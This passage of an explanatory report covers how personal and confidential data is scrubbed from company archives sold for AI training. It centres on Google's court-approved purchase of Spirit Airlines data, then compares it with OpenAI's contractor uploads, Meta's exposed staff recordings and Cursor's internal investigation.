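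For the remaining data, the union said it had won a more rigorous scrub and an independent assessor chosen in consultation with unions. Google must process the data in a secure environment, keep it confidential, and not try to re-identify anyone (Shepardson, 2026, *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*). EconoTimes adds that Google may not use the data to profile employees. These terms met several of the demands from Congress. Nobody has reported any change to who chooses and pays the scrubbing firm.

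Accounts differ on what the assessor will review. Shepardson and Smalley both report that the assessor will review the de-identified data. Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*, which draws on the union's court filing, describes a review of the scrubbing firm's own assessment of how easily someone could identify passengers or employees. The assessor must complete that review before the firm can certify the data. The difference matters because an assessor who reads only the firm's report will probably miss the same things the firm did. Checking a sample of messages might reveal the usernames that the firm never looked for.

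The sample would need careful design. Staff may well have pasted passwords into support tickets, but if the assessor drew 3,000 items at random from the emails, messages, files and support tickets, only about three would be support tickets and more than 2,300 would be Teams messages. The reported terms don't include a sample size, a minimum recall or a maximum residue.

Having people read every message would be too expensive. At 30 seconds each, 600 million messages would take 5 million hours, which at $20 an hour comes to $100 million, ten times the price of the data. A language model could read them for much less. If the messages average 200 tokens and the model costs 10 cents per million tokens, one pass costs $12,000. Even a model 30 times as expensive would cost $360,000. A pass like this would be a worthwhile second check if the model were different enough from the one that did the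 scrub.

The November filing still calls for the scrub to preserve links among the remaining records, according to Airways. Preserving them would be a particular problem under European rules. PPC Land reports that in July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a new test of anonymity. Data fails the test if someone could draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from it, even without linking it to an outside source. The Spirit agreement did not require the scrubbing firm to meet that test.

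Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. Smalley quotes a court filing in which Lane found that the procedures for de-identifying and preparing the data complied with the applicable data protection laws. He did not rule on a finished scrub. The union had made its withdrawal conditional on a final order that matched the terms it had agreed to. On 18 November, EconoTimes reported that the court had not yet entered the written order and that nobody had confirmed the transfer.

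### Spirit's code and other technical information

The reported terms require the firm to scrub personal data, but not Spirit's technical secrets. Removing those secrets would make little sense, because Google is buying them. According to PPC Land, the sale covers source code, algorithms, software architecture, technical specifications and the full history of changes to the code. It also includes financial models, contract drafts and board presentations.

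Spirit no longer competes with anyone, so it loses nothing if a rival learns its methods, but its former partners could still be harmed if their information gets out. Spirit's contracts, lawsuits or emails about mergers may contain suppliers' prices and another company's plans, and the scrubbing firm would have no reason to treat these as personal data. Spirit sold everything "as is", with no warranty that the material doesn't infringe other people's rights. Confidentiality agreements with those partners may still apply, but removing personal details wouldn't ensure compliance with them.

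The reported terms don't mention credentials either. Passwords for systems that Spirit has shut down are harmless now, but 372,585 saved code changes could easily include keys that still work on suppliers' systems.

The sale is therefore a useful example for a company that wants to remove personal details, but not for an AI laboratory that wants to remove research techniques from its notes. The residue formula doesn't help the laboratory much either, because reviewers have to agree on which notes reveal a technique before they can estimate the share that do. If one reviewer counts 2 per cent of the notes and another counts 6 per cent, the estimated residue triples even though the text and the detector haven't changed.

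### OpenAI's contractors, Meta and Cursor

Other companies have divided the work of scrubbing differently. *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays a January 2026 WIRED report that OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from their current and former jobs, such as spreadsheets, presentations and code. The stated purpose was to test OpenAI's models against skilled workers, not to train the models.

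OpenAI told the contractors to remove personal information, confidential data and details such as unreleased products or internal strategy. It pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for advice. They could also submit invented examples if these were realistic.

The person who did the work may recognise a secret that no outside reviewer would notice. But a former employee may not know what the old employer has since published or still protects, and can't easily ask. The contractors also had a reason to keep the files detailed, because OpenAI wanted their real work. The intellectual property lawyer Evan Brown told WIRED that OpenAI was taking a great risk by trusting contractors to decide what was confidential. Sharing even a well-scrubbed file could break a contractor's agreement with the employer who owns it.

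WIRED also reported that OpenAI considered acquiring data from closed companies but dropped the idea because of concerns about fully removing personal information. Google went ahead with Spirit despite the same difficulty.

In June 2026, Meta suspended a programme that recorded its staff's computer use because of a failure of access control. The exposed material included private conversations, performance-related information and transcriptions, according to screenshots described in TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Scrubbing the recordings before they were stored, rather than just before training, would have limited the damage. Unscrubbed files need protection for as long as the company keeps them.

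Less is known about the case of Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, than about the others. In the summer of 2026, while SpaceX was buying the company, Cursor was developing an AI agent called Grok Bot for SpaceX's AI unit. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor's engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before the August launch. The fact that Cursor staff investigated is not evidence that any confidential data reached SpaceX or that a model trained on it.

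| Case | Who does the scrub | Outside check | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit and Google | A firm acceptable to Google, which also pays it | Assessor chosen in consultation with unions | Court filings and the judge's approval |
| OpenAI's contractors | The contractors, with advice from ChatGPT | None reported | WIRED's report on internal documents |
| Meta's staff data | Meta | None reported | Meta confirmed the pause; details of the exposure come from leaked screenshots |
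| Cursor and SpaceX | Not reported | None reported | The Information's report of an internal investigation |

### A market for company files

Spirit's sale gives other failing companies a reference price. Even if the full $10 million is attributed to the archive's 600 million messages, each sold for less than 2 cents. One commentator quoted by PPC Land thought the data was worth three to five times as much, partly because a company such as Mercor, the other bidder, could have resold it to several AI laboratories.

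Mercor, which supplies training data, also showed interest in the unscrubbed files. According to The Next Web, which cites Business Insider, Mercor bid $5.2 million, then offered $7 million if it could take the raw data and anonymise it itself. The Next Web infers that Mercor valued the raw data more highly, which may be right, but bids were rising anyway, and Mercor became the backup buyer of the scrubbed data at $7.5 million.

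Almost all the companies in this market claim that no personally identifiable information goes into AI models, according to a WIRED article excerpted in EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. To test such claims, buyers and employees need to know how the seller measured recall, how many scrubbed documents people read, and whether the checkers were independent of the scrubbing firm.

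Spirit's employees won better terms because they had unions that could go to court within days of the auction. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji point out that most US workers aren't in a union and most US privacy laws don't cover workers. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said it would seek similar protections in its contracts with other airlines and press for federal and state laws to cover everyone else.
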